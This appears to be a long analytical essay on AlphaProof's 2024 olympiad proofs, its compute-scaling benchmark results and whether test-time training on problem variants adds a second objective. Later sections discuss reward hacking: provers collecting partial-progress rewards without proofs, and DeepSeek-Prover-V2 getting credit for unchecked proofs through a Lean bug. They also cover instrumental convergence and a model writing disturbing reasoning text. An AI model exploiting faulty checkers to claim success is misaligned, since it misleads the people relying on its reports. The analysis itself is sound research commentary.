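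In 2025 Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics, tested how much depends on this one idea by giving the problem to o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that writes proofs in ordinary language. The model had failed in about a dozen attempts without help, but it produced a valid proof when he told it to work with remainders on division by ab + 1 and to look for a suitable n. Burnham suspected that the model was close to finding the idea without the hint. AlphaProof may also have been close to finding it before training on any variants.

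The published proof can't show whether training on the variants made ab + 1 easier to find, because it would look the same either way. Better evidence would be the network's probability of proposing ab + 1 before and after that training. A large increase would show that the variants had helped.

### Problem 6 and proof by cases

Only five contestants fully solved Problem 6. It concerns functions f that take rational numbers to rational numbers and satisfy at least one of these two equations for every choice of x and y:

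f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x reaches it, since f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise.

The difficulty is the word "or", since a different equation may hold for each pair x, y. A proof in the usual human style gets around this by establishing general facts about f:

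1. When y = x, the two equations are the same, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x.
2. If f(a) = f(b), setting x = a and y = b and using step 1 gives a = b under either equation, so f never takes the same value twice. Step 1 with x = 0 says that f(f(0)) = f(0), and therefore f(0) = 0.
3. Setting y = −f(x) gives f(−f(x)) = −x under either equation. So f has an inverse h, with h(t) = −f(−t), and f(r) + f(−r) is the same as f(r) − h(r). Call this g(r).
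4. Writing z for f(y) turns the original condition into a simpler one: for all x and z, f(x) + h(z) equals either f(x + z) or h(x + z).
5. Suppose g(x) and g(z) are different and neither is 0. Let w = x + z. By step 4, f(x) + h(z) and f(z) + h(x) must each be f(w) or h(w), and they are different because g(x) and g(z) are. So one of them is f(w). Swapping x and z if necessary, let it be f(x) + h(z). Now apply step 4 to w and −z, which add up to x. It says that f(w) + h(−z), which works out as f(x) − g(z), equals either f(x) or h(x). Since h(x) = f(x) − g(x), this means that g(z) is either 0 or g(x), which contradicts the assumption.

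So g takes at most one value other than 0. Since g(0) = 0, it takes at most two values in all.

AlphaProof's proof is very different. As far as Burnham could tell, it establishes nothing general about f. It repeatedly applies the condition to particular expressions and works through the resulting cases. Each use splits the argument in two, so ten successive uses could produce up to 1,024 cases, although many end early in a contradiction. This approach is hopeless for a contestant with a few hours, but much less so for a machine that can check each case without losing track.

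Burnham found this disappointing for such a hard problem and doubted that a mathematician would want to study the proof's structure. He argued that training systems only on whether they reach a correct result does not push them toward an illuminating proof when a laborious one is easier to find. AlphaProof's penalty for each step favors shorter proofs, but a proof can be short without explaining much.

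To show that 2 is the smallest possible bound, AlphaProof also had to construct a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, which case-checking on an arbitrary f can't provide. Gowers said he was very impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", but Google DeepMind doesn't say which construction he meant. He may have meant this function or the extra point that AlphaGeometry 2 added to the diagram in Problem 4. An unreadable proof can also be useful. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, pointed out in Wieser's thread that mathematicians often want to know whether a smaller statement is true before they build on it, and that a reliable "yes" would help even if nobody could understand the reason.

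If training on variants helped here, it probably made the prover better at a routine. Most variants of Problem 6 would keep its either-or condition, so the network would learn from their proofs which values to substitute and how to handle the resulting cases. That is adaptation, even though the network would learn no new concept. But a long search without variants might have produced the same kind of proof, so the proof's style isn't evidence that the variants were necessary.

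### The two combinatorics problems

Difficulty for human contestants does not explain why AlphaProof solved Problems 2 and 6 but not Problems 3 and 5. Problem 3, which eight contestants fully solved, was about as hard for them as Problem 6, and Problem 5 was of medium difficulty, like Problem 2. A problem's subject is a better guide to whether AlphaProof can solve it. On a benchmark of past olympiad problems, Hubert and colleagues report a solve rate of 20.3% in combinatorics even with the most computing they tried, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

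Problem 3 is about a sequence that begins with any finite list of positive whole numbers. After that, each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence is

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, …

Here every second term is 1. The task is to prove that, whatever the starting list, either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. Myers found this easy to state in Lean, but his formal proof was longer than his proof of Problem 5, which was already longer than any olympiad proof in the two main Lean collections at the time. People usually solve the problem by inventing a diagram to track the counts and proving a series of facts about it. Unlike the equations in Problem 6, the counting rule doesn't suggest an obvious first move.

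Problem 5, by contrast, has a short solution but is awkward to state. A snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top and tries again, remembering where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across.

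The answer is three attempts. Two are not enough, because the snail may meet a monster in the first cell it enters in the second row and, on the next attempt, another in the first cell it enters in the third row. With three, the snail can use the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If that monster isn't at the edge of the board, the rest of its column is safe, so the snail can use its two remaining attempts to try going around the monster on each side and then straight down the column. At least one side works because the third row has only one monster. If the monster is at the edge, a staircase-shaped path on the second attempt leads to a solution by the third.

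To put the snail problem into Lean, someone has to define a path, what the snail learns from a failed attempt, and a strategy, which is a rule for picking the next path from what the snail has learned. The formal statement is then that one strategy works within three attempts for every arrangement of monsters. A small mistake here changes the problem. If the statement is instead that for every arrangement there is a strategy that works, the strategy can depend on where the monsters are. The answer then becomes one attempt, because 2,022 monsters in 2,023 columns always leave one column free.

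The DeepMind team reportedly needed more than a day to write its version of the problem statement. Myers warned in Wieser's thread that the problem would be easy to misstate unless one also formalized a solution. He preferred to build the statement from many separate definitions, whereas DeepMind put everything into the assumptions of a single theorem. Wieser said the team had not released its statements of Problems 3 and 5, so outsiders cannot judge whether the wording made either problem harder for the prover.

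The *Nature* article, in a passage quoted in Wieser's 2025 thread, says that Gemini found the correct answer to every problem that needed one, including Problem 5, so a bad guess did not cause the failure there. Variants may not have helped much with the proof. A computer can check every arrangement on a smaller board, but that need not reveal a strategy for a large one, and paths, memory and strategies would be just as cumbersome to express in each variant.

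### What a single contest leaves open

Google DeepMind's account of the contest does not include a run in which AlphaProof attempted the same problems without training on variants. AlphaProof's three successes might have depended on that training, on the main training that preceded it, or on days of searching. It did not solve Problem 3 even with an extra day, so training on variants did not guarantee progress.

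Five problems are also too few to measure a prover's ability. Suppose a prover has the same chance of solving each of the five problems AlphaProof attempted, and that the outcomes are independent. With a 30% chance on each, it would solve three or more about 16% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would solve three or fewer about 26% of the time. AlphaProof's three solutions are therefore compatible with very different levels of ability. The score also depends on the choice of subjects, and replacing one combinatorics problem with an algebra problem could easily have produced a gold-medal score.

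Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point about the 2025 contest. The five problems that AI systems solved that year were no harder than ones they could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved, so the gold-medal scores gave little information about progress. The 2024 contest was more informative in one respect, because AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which was very hard for people. But that result reflects the whole system and doesn't isolate the variants' contribution.

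Outside checks do not help with this question either. Anyone can run the published proofs from AlphaProof's 2024 run through Lean, but that does not reveal how the system found them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that after the 2025 contest, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the AI systems' methods, including the computing they used, any human involvement, and whether the results were reproducible.

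There is some doubt about whether AlphaProof could repeat its result. In February 2026, a reader asked in Wieser's thread why a figure in the *Nature* article marks the 2024 Problem 2 as unsolved even though the article includes AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody had replied by the end of that month. The figure may show a separate benchmark run with a different computing budget. If so, AlphaProof solved the problem in one run and failed in another, and a failure during the contest would have reduced the combined score from 28 points to 21.

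## What more computing bought on benchmark problems

A large collection of old problems measures a prover more reliably than a single contest. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on two such collections, and their supplement gives the share of problems it solved at four levels of computing. AlphaProof only searched at the two lower levels and also used test-time RL at the two higher ones. The supplement gives the higher levels in TPU-days, each equal to one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

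### Past olympiad and Putnam problems

The first collection, formal-imo, consists of past olympiad problems stated in Lean. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, when a problem asks for an answer, the statement already includes it. The benchmark therefore tests only proving, whereas at the 2024 contest Gemini first had to guess the answers.

The collection leaves out geometry and a few problems that nobody has formalized in Lean. Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, noted that one of these is a 2012 problem about a guessing game with a liar, and a member of the AlphaProof team replied that a correct version had not seemed worth the time. Myers also cautioned against taking subject labels too seriously. When he was helping to prepare the 2019 olympiad, one problem was classified as geometry for a while before the organizers moved it to combinatorics. A gap of a few points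 between subjects could come from such labeling decisions.

The second collection, putnam-test, comes from PutnamBench, a set of Lean problems from the Putnam Competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

### Solve rates at four budgets

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
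| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

From left to right, the budget grows by factors of 360, 100 and 10, so the largest is 360,000 times the smallest. With the smallest budget, two minutes on one chip, AlphaProof still solved 44.8% of the olympiad algebra problems, more than three-fifths of the share it solved with the largest. Most of its ability in algebra came from main training, before it saw any variants.

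Some of that early success could reflect familiarity with the problems. Rute raised this concern in 2024 about another prover, DeepSeek-Prover. He argued that if its training collection included the benchmark problems in ordinary language, the prover had already attempted each one many times during training. Past olympiad problems are easy to find online, and the supplement does not list the sources of the million problems that DeepMind translated. If benchmark problems were among them, the search rates would overstate performance on new problems, and the table could understate how much training on variants adds there.

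Moving from 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days of test-time RL added 14.8 percentage points in olympiad algebra, 9.0 in number theory and 4.1 in combinatorics. A further tenfold increase in computing added 4.7, 5.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. In combinatorics, the solve rates before and after that tenfold increase match 13 and 15 problems out of 74, the smallest total that fits both rates. If 74 is the right total, the increase led to two more solved problems, a difference that could easily come from luck in a single run.

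The Putnam results show less sign of leveling off. The last tenfold increase in computing added 12.8 points in algebra and 12.5 in analysis, more than the hundredfold increase before it (7.5 and 8.8). AlphaProof might have solved more of these problems with a budget above 500 TPU-days.

The Putnam geometry figures may contain an error. The printed rate rises from 4.3% to 39.5% with more search, then falls to 30.0% when AlphaProof gets test-time RL and a hundred times as much computing. No other subject's rate falls. The number-theory rate at 12 TPU-hours is also 39.5%, so someone may have copied it into the geometry column. Chance could explain the fall, because the last two geometry rates fit 6 and 7 solved problems out of 20, and 39.5% would be about 8. But the rise from 4.3% would be the largest in the table by a wide margin, which makes a copying error more likely. The column is therefore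 poor evidence that test-time RL made AlphaProof worse at geometry.

### The cost of each extra solution

Suppose someone has 100 olympiad algebra problems and uses each larger budget only on the problems that remain unsolved. The rates in the table then imply roughly these costs:

| Stage | Problems attempted | Total cost in TPU-days | New solutions | Cost per new solution in TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
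| Search, 12 TPU-hours each | 100 | 50 | 53 | 1 |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days each | 47 | 2,350 | 15 | 160 |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days each | 32 | 16,000 | 5 | 3,400 |

The calculation assumes that AlphaProof would solve every problem with a larger compute budget that it solves with a smaller one, and that every attempt uses its whole budget. AlphaProof would use less compute if it stopped as soon as it found a proof. In combinatorics, the last stage would take about 15,000 TPU-days per new solution, because it solves so few of the remaining problems.

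*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists AlphaProof's reported computing use as 100,000 TPU-days for autoformalization, 80,000 for main reinforcement learning and up to 500 for each problem at test time. Main reinforcement learning covered 80 million statements, averaging about a minute and a half of one chip's time on each. At 500 TPU-days per problem, 160 problems would use as much computing as all of main reinforcement learning.

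About 170 TPUs running in parallel could supply 500 TPU-days of computing in three days, the longest that AlphaProof took on any problem it solved at the 2024 contest. However, the amount of computing used at that contest is not established, so the benchmark figures may not apply to it.

These are the results of a 2024 system, and newer provers do much better with much less computing. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, report solving 87.9% of PutnamBench with 10 days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. They give AlphaProof's overall Putnam rate as 56.1% at 500 TPU-days. The two percentages are not directly comparable because AlphaProof's comes from putnam-test and Seed-Prover's from the full collection of 660 problems.

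Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that another prover, Aleph, had solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems by January 6, 2026, at an average cost of about $68 per solution. Logical Intelligence has since reported proofs of all 672. For comparison, 500 TPU-days is 12,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $12,000 even at an illustrative price of one dollar an hour.

### Why the table cannot isolate learning

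The table has no row for search alone at 50 TPU-days, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on variants and how much came from the hundredfold increase in computing.

A rough estimate is still possible. In olympiad algebra, a 360-fold increase in search raised the solve rate by 8.3 points, or about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase. If search had continued to improve at that pace, another hundredfold increase would have added about 6.5 points and brought the rate to 59.6%. Test-time RL reached 67.9%. The same calculation for the other subjects, leaving out the doubtful geometry column, gives a mixed result:

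| Subject | Search alone at 50 TPU-days (projected) | Test-time RL at 50 TPU-days (measured) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 59.6% | 67.9% | +8.3 |
| Olympiad number theory | 79.1% | 70.3% | −8.8 |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 15.3% | 17.6% | +2.3 |
| Putnam algebra | 52.4% | 48.7% | −3.7 |
| Putnam analysis | 45.3% | 51.8% | +6.5 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.9% | 27.8% | +10.9 |
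| Putnam number theory | 49.1% | 57.6% | +8.5 |

Test-time RL does better than the projection in five subjects and worse in two. The projection is crude because it draws a straight line through only two points for each subject. A straight line is plausible because Chen and colleagues found that Seed-Prover's solve rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied its computing. But a prover can also run out of problems it is able to solve. The projected 79.1% in olympiad number theory is higher than AlphaProof achieved even with 500 TPU-days, so it probably overstates what search could have done. If the gains from search do level off, training accounts for more of the improvement than these differences suggest.

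The linear algebra results are the clearest hint that training helped. Using 360 times as much search raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%, while test-time RL raised it to 27.8% and then 38.9%. Search seems to have stalled on problems that training made solvable. However, the last three rates are consistent with 3, 5 and 7 problems solved out of 18, so the evidence comes from only a few problems.

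Comparing the two test-time RL budgets keeps the method the same, but it doesn't show what made the difference. AlphaProof could have used the extra 450 TPU-days to train on more variants, train longer on the same ones, or search longer for a proof of the target, and the supplement doesn't break the budget down by use.

### Runs that would separate the causes

If every version of the prover had 50 TPU-days per problem, the existing test-time RL results could serve as one arm of a fair test. The other arms, starting from the same network, would be:

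| Run | Training during the attempt | What a comparison with test-time RL would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | None | Whether learning is a better use of computing than more search |
| Target only | On attempts at the target | Whether the variants help |
| Unrelated problems | On statements from the general collection | Whether the practice has to relate to the target |
| Another target's variants | On variants of a different problem in the same subject | Whether the prover adapts to the problem or only to its subject |

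The target-only run is possible before the prover has solved the target, because the prover can train on subgoals it proved during failed searches. In the gcd problem from the 2024 olympiad, for example, the prover could prove that the gcd is constant when a = b = 1 long before it could prove that no other pair works. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's training set at test time as the target together with its variants, so the target-only run would change the loop only by removing the variants.

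Training on unrelated problems is an important control because AlphaProof may not have finished learning when main training ended, so more practice of any kind might have improved it. That practice would also have helped with every target at once, whereas test-time RL requires a separate round of training for each. At 500 TPU-days per target, test-time RL on 100 targets uses 50,000 TPU-days, which could have extended main reinforcement learning by more than 60%. If the longer general training solved as many of the 100 problems, there would be little reason to specialize the network for each one.

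The comparison would also have to count all the computing used. Writing millions of variants with a language model takes computing, and it is unclear whether AlphaProof's budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days include it. A version that only searches should get an equal amount of extra search. Each version should also run several times on each problem, since luck can decide whether a prover finds a particular proof.

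### The nearest published comparisons

No published experiment appears to have made these comparisons for AlphaProof. Outsiders can't easily make them, because DeepMind has not released the system's code or training data. Kripner and Straka built an open prover that follows AlphaProof's search method, but they lacked the computing power to test most of its components separately. The one they did test, a way of making the network propose more varied tactics, improved the solve rate by 2.0 percentage points in very short searches. By their conversion from chip time to arithmetic operations, AlphaProof was allotted about a hundred times as much computation for a single hard problem as they used for their entire final training run and evaluation.

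*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) compares repairing a failed Lean proof with generating new attempts under a fixed computing budget, and notes that the published work on AlphaProof and several other systems does not isolate that choice. The same design would also suit the broader question of test-time RL, by comparing training on variants with further search under the same budget.

The closest evidence on learning during an attempt comes from a different prover. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that attempts a problem and a set of generated lemmas, retrains on records of those attempts, and tries again. Before the 2025 olympiad, this method solved difficult problems that the original network had not solved "at the same search budget". This is better evidence for learning than AlphaProof's table because the amount of search was the same. But if the budget covered only search, the retraining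 was extra computing that the original network did not get. The system also practiced on the problem itself and on lemmas meant to help prove it, so its success does not show that AlphaProof's looser variants, such as special cases, were worth the computing they used.

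## Whether training on variants adds a second objective

The benchmark results don't show how much the variants helped, but AlphaProof was rewarded for settling them. Whether this gave it a second objective depends on what "objective" means. If it means what is rewarded, variants broaden it from one statement to a great many. If it means what the engineers built the outer loop to achieve, that is still only proving the target. If it means what the trained network has come to pursue, there is no known evidence that the network has any goal of its own, but nobody appears to have examined it for one.

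### Average return and a proof of the target

The return is the total reward from one attempt. If training attempts statement x with frequency w(x), it tends to raise the average

J(θ) = Σ w(x) · E[G(x, θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, G(x, θ) is the return from one proof search on x, and E averages over the luck of the search. The sum covers the variants and the target T. A user who wants a proof of T has a simpler criterion:

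U = 1 if Lean accepts a proof of T at any point in the run, and U = 0 otherwise.

J and U can disagree about which network is better. Suppose that the training set contains the target and 999 variants, that the system attempts each equally often, and that a proof earns 1 and a failure 0:

| | Success on each variant | Success on the target | Average over all 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 0% | 59.94% |
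| Network B | 40% | 50% | 40.01% |

Network A does much better on average but never proves the target. Network B would do better on average only if the system made more than about 29% of its attempts on the target.

The user also needs only one success. A network that proves the target 1% of the time adds almost nothing to the average, yet it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. However, U cannot guide training on a hard problem, because it stays at 0 until a proof is found.

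J describes the training only roughly, because AlphaProof trains the network on accepted proofs rather than raising the average return directly. Training on these proofs should usually raise the return on similar statements.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, define a relation between theorems that would tie J to U. They link two theorems if every prover of a given type has success rates on them that differ by at most a small amount ε. If ε is 0.1 and a variant is linked to the target, a network that proves the variant 80% of the time must prove the target at least 70% of the time. If the variant is five links away, that minimum falls to 30%.

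Many of AlphaProof's variants probably had no such link to the target. For example, a prover might solve the gcd problem every time for b = 1 without ever solving it for all b.

### One point off per tactic

AlphaProof's reward may differ from the user's criterion even without variants, because it reportedly subtracts a point for each tactic. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* and the student slides both give this figure, but the supplement by Hubert and colleagues does not state the reward. Some search settings in the supplement are consistent with values that count tactics. For example, the search applies a penalty of 32 to the value of unexplored options, which would be odd if values ranged from 0 to 1 but makes sense if they count the tactics still needed.

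Another setting is a "value discount" of 0.99. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which adapts AlphaProof's search to proofs about security protocols, describes how such a discount, γ, converts a value V into a score of γ^(−1−V). If AlphaProof does the same with step counts, a state n tactics from a complete proof scores 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The score is 1 for one tactic, 0.91 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred, so the search tends to favor routes that look short.

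A preference for short proofs can conflict with finding any proof. Suppose one network proves the target in 60% of its attempts, using 30 tactics per proof, while another succeeds in 50% and uses 10. If each tactic in a successful proof scores −1 and a failed attempt scores −100, their average returns are −58 and −55, so the network that succeeds less often has the higher return. How AlphaProof scored failures is not established, and a different penalty could reverse the order.

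"Short" may also have an unusual meaning here. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, when a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts toward the return. Ten successive rounds of two-way splits can produce 1,024 cases. If one more tactic closes each case, the proof contains 2,047 tactics but loses only 11 points, while a proof with 20 consecutive steps and no cases loses 20. If this account is right, the penalty did little to discourage the heavy casework in AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 and may even have encouraged it.

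A reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise avoids the conflict. On a single statement, the average reward equals the chance of producing an accepted proof. However, the network learns little from failed attempts. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, therefore add a score for each tactic. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score and those from the error onward get another. They found that this worked better than the simple reward in most settings.

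A prover can collect rewards for partial progress without ever proving the theorem, a risk that *TacticZero* (2021) had to address. This earlier prover earned 15 points for proving a theorem, or 5 if it had already been proving that theorem more often than average. It also earned 0.1 for a step that created subgoals and 0.2 for one that solved a subgoal. An attempt lasted at most 50 steps, so a prover that alternately created and solved subgoals could collect 7.5 points without a proof, more than it would earn for an easy proof. *TacticZero* deducted 5 points for failure, which cut this total to 2.5. Progress on subgoals is clearly a second objective, because it is rewarded even when it doesn't lead to a proof.

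In other systems, the only objective is a short proof. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten valid proofs, and the reward is the fraction of the proof that it removes. The system also uses test-time RL, but it trains directly on the proofs it has to shorten. It doesn't need variants because it starts with a valid proof and gets a reward for every small cut. AlphaProof had no comparable partial reward for getting closer to a proof of its target.

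### The case that nothing is added

An attempt on a variant seems to follow the same rules as an attempt on the target, and the return depends only on the statement being attempted. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes a proof state with no label for the target, so the network could tell the target from a variant only by its mathematical content. The network also has no action to select a different statement, so it can't switch from the target to an easier one.

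In main training, AlphaProof already had a collection of 80 million statements to practice on, and its task for each was to prove or disprove it in few steps. The task is the same for variants, so from this point of view test-time RL adds new exercises without adding a new objective. If each variant counted as a separate objective, AlphaProof would have had millions of objectives before test-time RL.

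The argument is right about any single episode, but it doesn't show that the training as a whole still works toward proving the target, because every episode changes the same weights. Networks A and B follow identical rules in every attempt, yet the one that never proves the target has the higher average return. In the gcd problem, for example, a network could raise its average return by improving only on bounded cases.

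Training on variants widens the range of statements that can earn AlphaProof a reward, but it doesn't change what earns a reward on each one. The likely harm to the user is wasted computing, because AlphaProof may become very good at variants that don't help it prove the target. But it earns no extra reward for leaving the target unproved.

### Systems that train their problem generators

The prover is not rewarded for getting particular problems. Some other systems do train a model to choose or invent problems, and a second objective is easy to identify in those systems.

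*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a Self-play Theorem Prover in which a conjecturer invents statements and a prover tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the current prover proves only rarely. As the prover improves, old conjectures become too easy and the conjecturer has to produce harder ones. The method proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with 13.1% for the best previous result.

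The conjecturer's task includes no target statement. A conjecture is good training material if it is difficult for the prover, whether or not it would interest a mathematician. *STP* adds filters that reject inelegant conjectures, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the conjectures still tend to cluster around particular topics, even when the starting material is varied.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a more concrete example of what this pressure can produce. Minimo starts with only the axioms of a small area of mathematics and uses one language model both to write conjectures and to guide the proof search. After each round, it ranks the proofs it found by how unlikely the current model was to produce them. It labels the least likely 10% "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial", and the rest "easy". Minimo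 trains the model to write conjectures that match a given label, then prompts it for hard ones.

Minimo got better at proving textbook theorems that it had never trained on, but it usually made its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves others unchanged, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Both sides equal e, but the proof took nine steps. The conjecture met the standard for difficulty despite having no mathematical interest.

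Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover select training examples rather than giving the conjecturer a numerical reward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the reward out explicitly. They train a single language model to propose programming tasks and to solve them, while a program that runs code checks the answers. Each correct answer earns 1. Each proposed task earns 1 minus the model's average success rate on it, or 0 if the model always or never succeeds. With eight attempts per task, the rewards would be:

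| Correct answers out of 8 | Reward for proposing the task | Average reward for solving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards pull in opposite directions once the model succeeds at all. As it learns to solve a task, it earns more for its answers and less for having proposed the task. The formal objective adds the two together and multiplies the solving reward by a constant λ. For a task with success rate p, strictly between 0 and 1, the total is

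(1 − p) + λp = 1 − (1 − λ)p.

If λ is less than 1, this total is highest for tasks that the model seldom solves. Taken literally, the formula would reward the model for doing badly on its own problems. In practice, training rewards each output only for its own role, so a wrong answer gets no extra reward. But the same weights are still trained both to solve tasks and to find tasks that are hard to solve.

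This second objective can be useful. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of the system improved on mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 and 15.2 points on average, although they practiced only on programming tasks they had proposed themselves. It is hard to decide what the generator should aim for. Chen and Li prove that, under certain conditions, a conjecturer that moves at random between linked theorems makes the number of theorems the prover can prove grow exponentially. But they note that this number alone is a poor goal, since a prover could increase it with ever more complicated arithmetic. Their alternative also counts theorems within a few links of those already proved, so if two provers have each proved six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in different areas would score higher.

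AlphaProof didn't need such a measure of good mathematics because it had a target statement to prove. Its matchmaker also favored certain statements, but it followed a fixed rule and could choose only among statements that another component had written, so it couldn't learn to make statements harder by padding them. No known account describes any training of AlphaProof's variant generator.

If DeepMind did train the generator on the prover's results, the answer would change. A reward for variants of suitable difficulty would be easy to calculate, but the generator could drift away from the target, much as Minimo's conjectures drifted toward greater length. A reward for variants that improve the prover's chances on the target would keep the generator directed at it, but would be much harder to calculate, since on a difficult problem those chances may look like zero until the run succeeds.

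### Improvement as a means

Even if proving the variants is not a goal of the prover, someone could object that the system as a whole has gained a goal. AlphaProof changes its own network so that it can prove the target, and according to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different agents would seek to get better at their tasks as a means to their ends. In their abstract, Hubert and colleagues describe the purpose of test-time RL as adaptation to the specific problem.

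Training on variants does not make improvement a second objective for AlphaProof. If improvement were an objective in itself, training would continue after AlphaProof proved the target, since it might still make the network better at gcd problems. According to DeepMind's description, the loop runs only until it finds a full solution.

Training on variants also differs somewhat from an ordinary means to an end. A mathematician who found that special cases were leading nowhere would drop them and try something else. No published description of AlphaProof includes a component that measures whether the variants are helping with the target, or one that compares another day of training with another day of search. If all the variants were useless, the system would presumably keep training on them until it ran out of computing. The engineers, rather than the system, reasoned that practice would help,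 and they wrote it into the program in advance.

Minsky's hypothetical theorem prover works out for itself that more computers would help. Instrumental convergence concerns agents like this, which choose their means by predicting the effects. AlphaProof trains on variants without predicting that this will help, so its self-improvement is not evidence that a theorem prover will come up with such plans by itself. If a different outer loop estimated the chance of a proof under several plans, and used those estimates to choose between more variants, more search and a request for more chips, it would be doing instrumental reasoning, even if its only final goal were to prove the target statement.

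The distinction has little bearing on how capable the system becomes. An improved network is just as good at proving theorems whether engineers scheduled its training or a controller chose to train it.

### Habits and aims in the network

Training can leave a network with tendencies that its reward doesn't specify, and AlphaProof has some odd ones. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues includes AlphaProof's proof of a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral. The proof begins by choosing a default real number, which it doesn't need. Later it splits into two cases, according to whether any real numbers exist, and rules out the case where none do. Elsewhere in the supplement, AlphaProof wraps simple expressions in two or three pairs of redundant parentheses and names a variable `and`.

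None of these habits helps to prove anything, and the unnecessary tactics should even lower the score. The habits may persist because the network learns from whole accepted proofs, including the steps that weren't needed. They aren't evidence about variants in particular, since the supplement doesn't say whether AlphaProof had trained on variants before it found this proof.

A habit is also much less than an aim, because a network with an aim would reach the same result in different ways as circumstances changed. One could test for this after training on variants of the gcd problem. If the network started to introduce expressions like ab + 1 in unrelated problems where they are useless, that would be a habit left over from practice. If the experimenter then blocked the usual tactic and the network found another way to introduce the expression, even though this lowered its reward, the case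 for an aim would be stronger. No such experiment on AlphaProof appears to exist.

The prover's design gives some reason to expect habits rather than aims. The tree search does the planning, and it starts afresh from the statement it receives. The network suggests steps and estimates the distance to a proof of that statement. Neither function requires the network to represent later statements or its own training. Its 3 billion parameters could still contain such a representation, but the task gives little reason for one to form.

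Zhao and colleagues report more worrying behavior in a different kind of system, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When trained by their method, it occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The reward was not designed to encourage these passages. But Llama had learned from a broad range of human writing and could write in ordinary language, so the passages could reflect that writing rather than a new goal. AlphaProof's prover writes only tactics, so it has less opportunity to produce alarming text, but researchers also have fewer clues about what the network has learned.

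### What Lean's acceptance is worth

Lean checks proofs only against the formal statement, so a faulty variant does as little harm as a mistranslated problem in main training. For example, if the generator accidentally gives a variant contradictory assumptions, such as a < b and b ≤ a, a single tactic proves it, because anything follows from a contradiction. AlphaProof then gets the best possible return but learns almost nothing, and wastes only a little compute.

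With the same slip in the target, the run would end with U equal to 1 and a proof that taught the user nothing about the original problem. More training on variants can't correct this, because the loop has only the formal statement and nothing to compare it with. The success criterion is therefore exact only for the formal statement, and people have to check that this statement translates the original problem correctly.

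A system can also earn a reward on a correct statement without proving it if the checking is faulty. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that older versions of Lean sometimes reported success for a tactic when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three of the model's claimed solutions relied on this, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model's developers reported the problem. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

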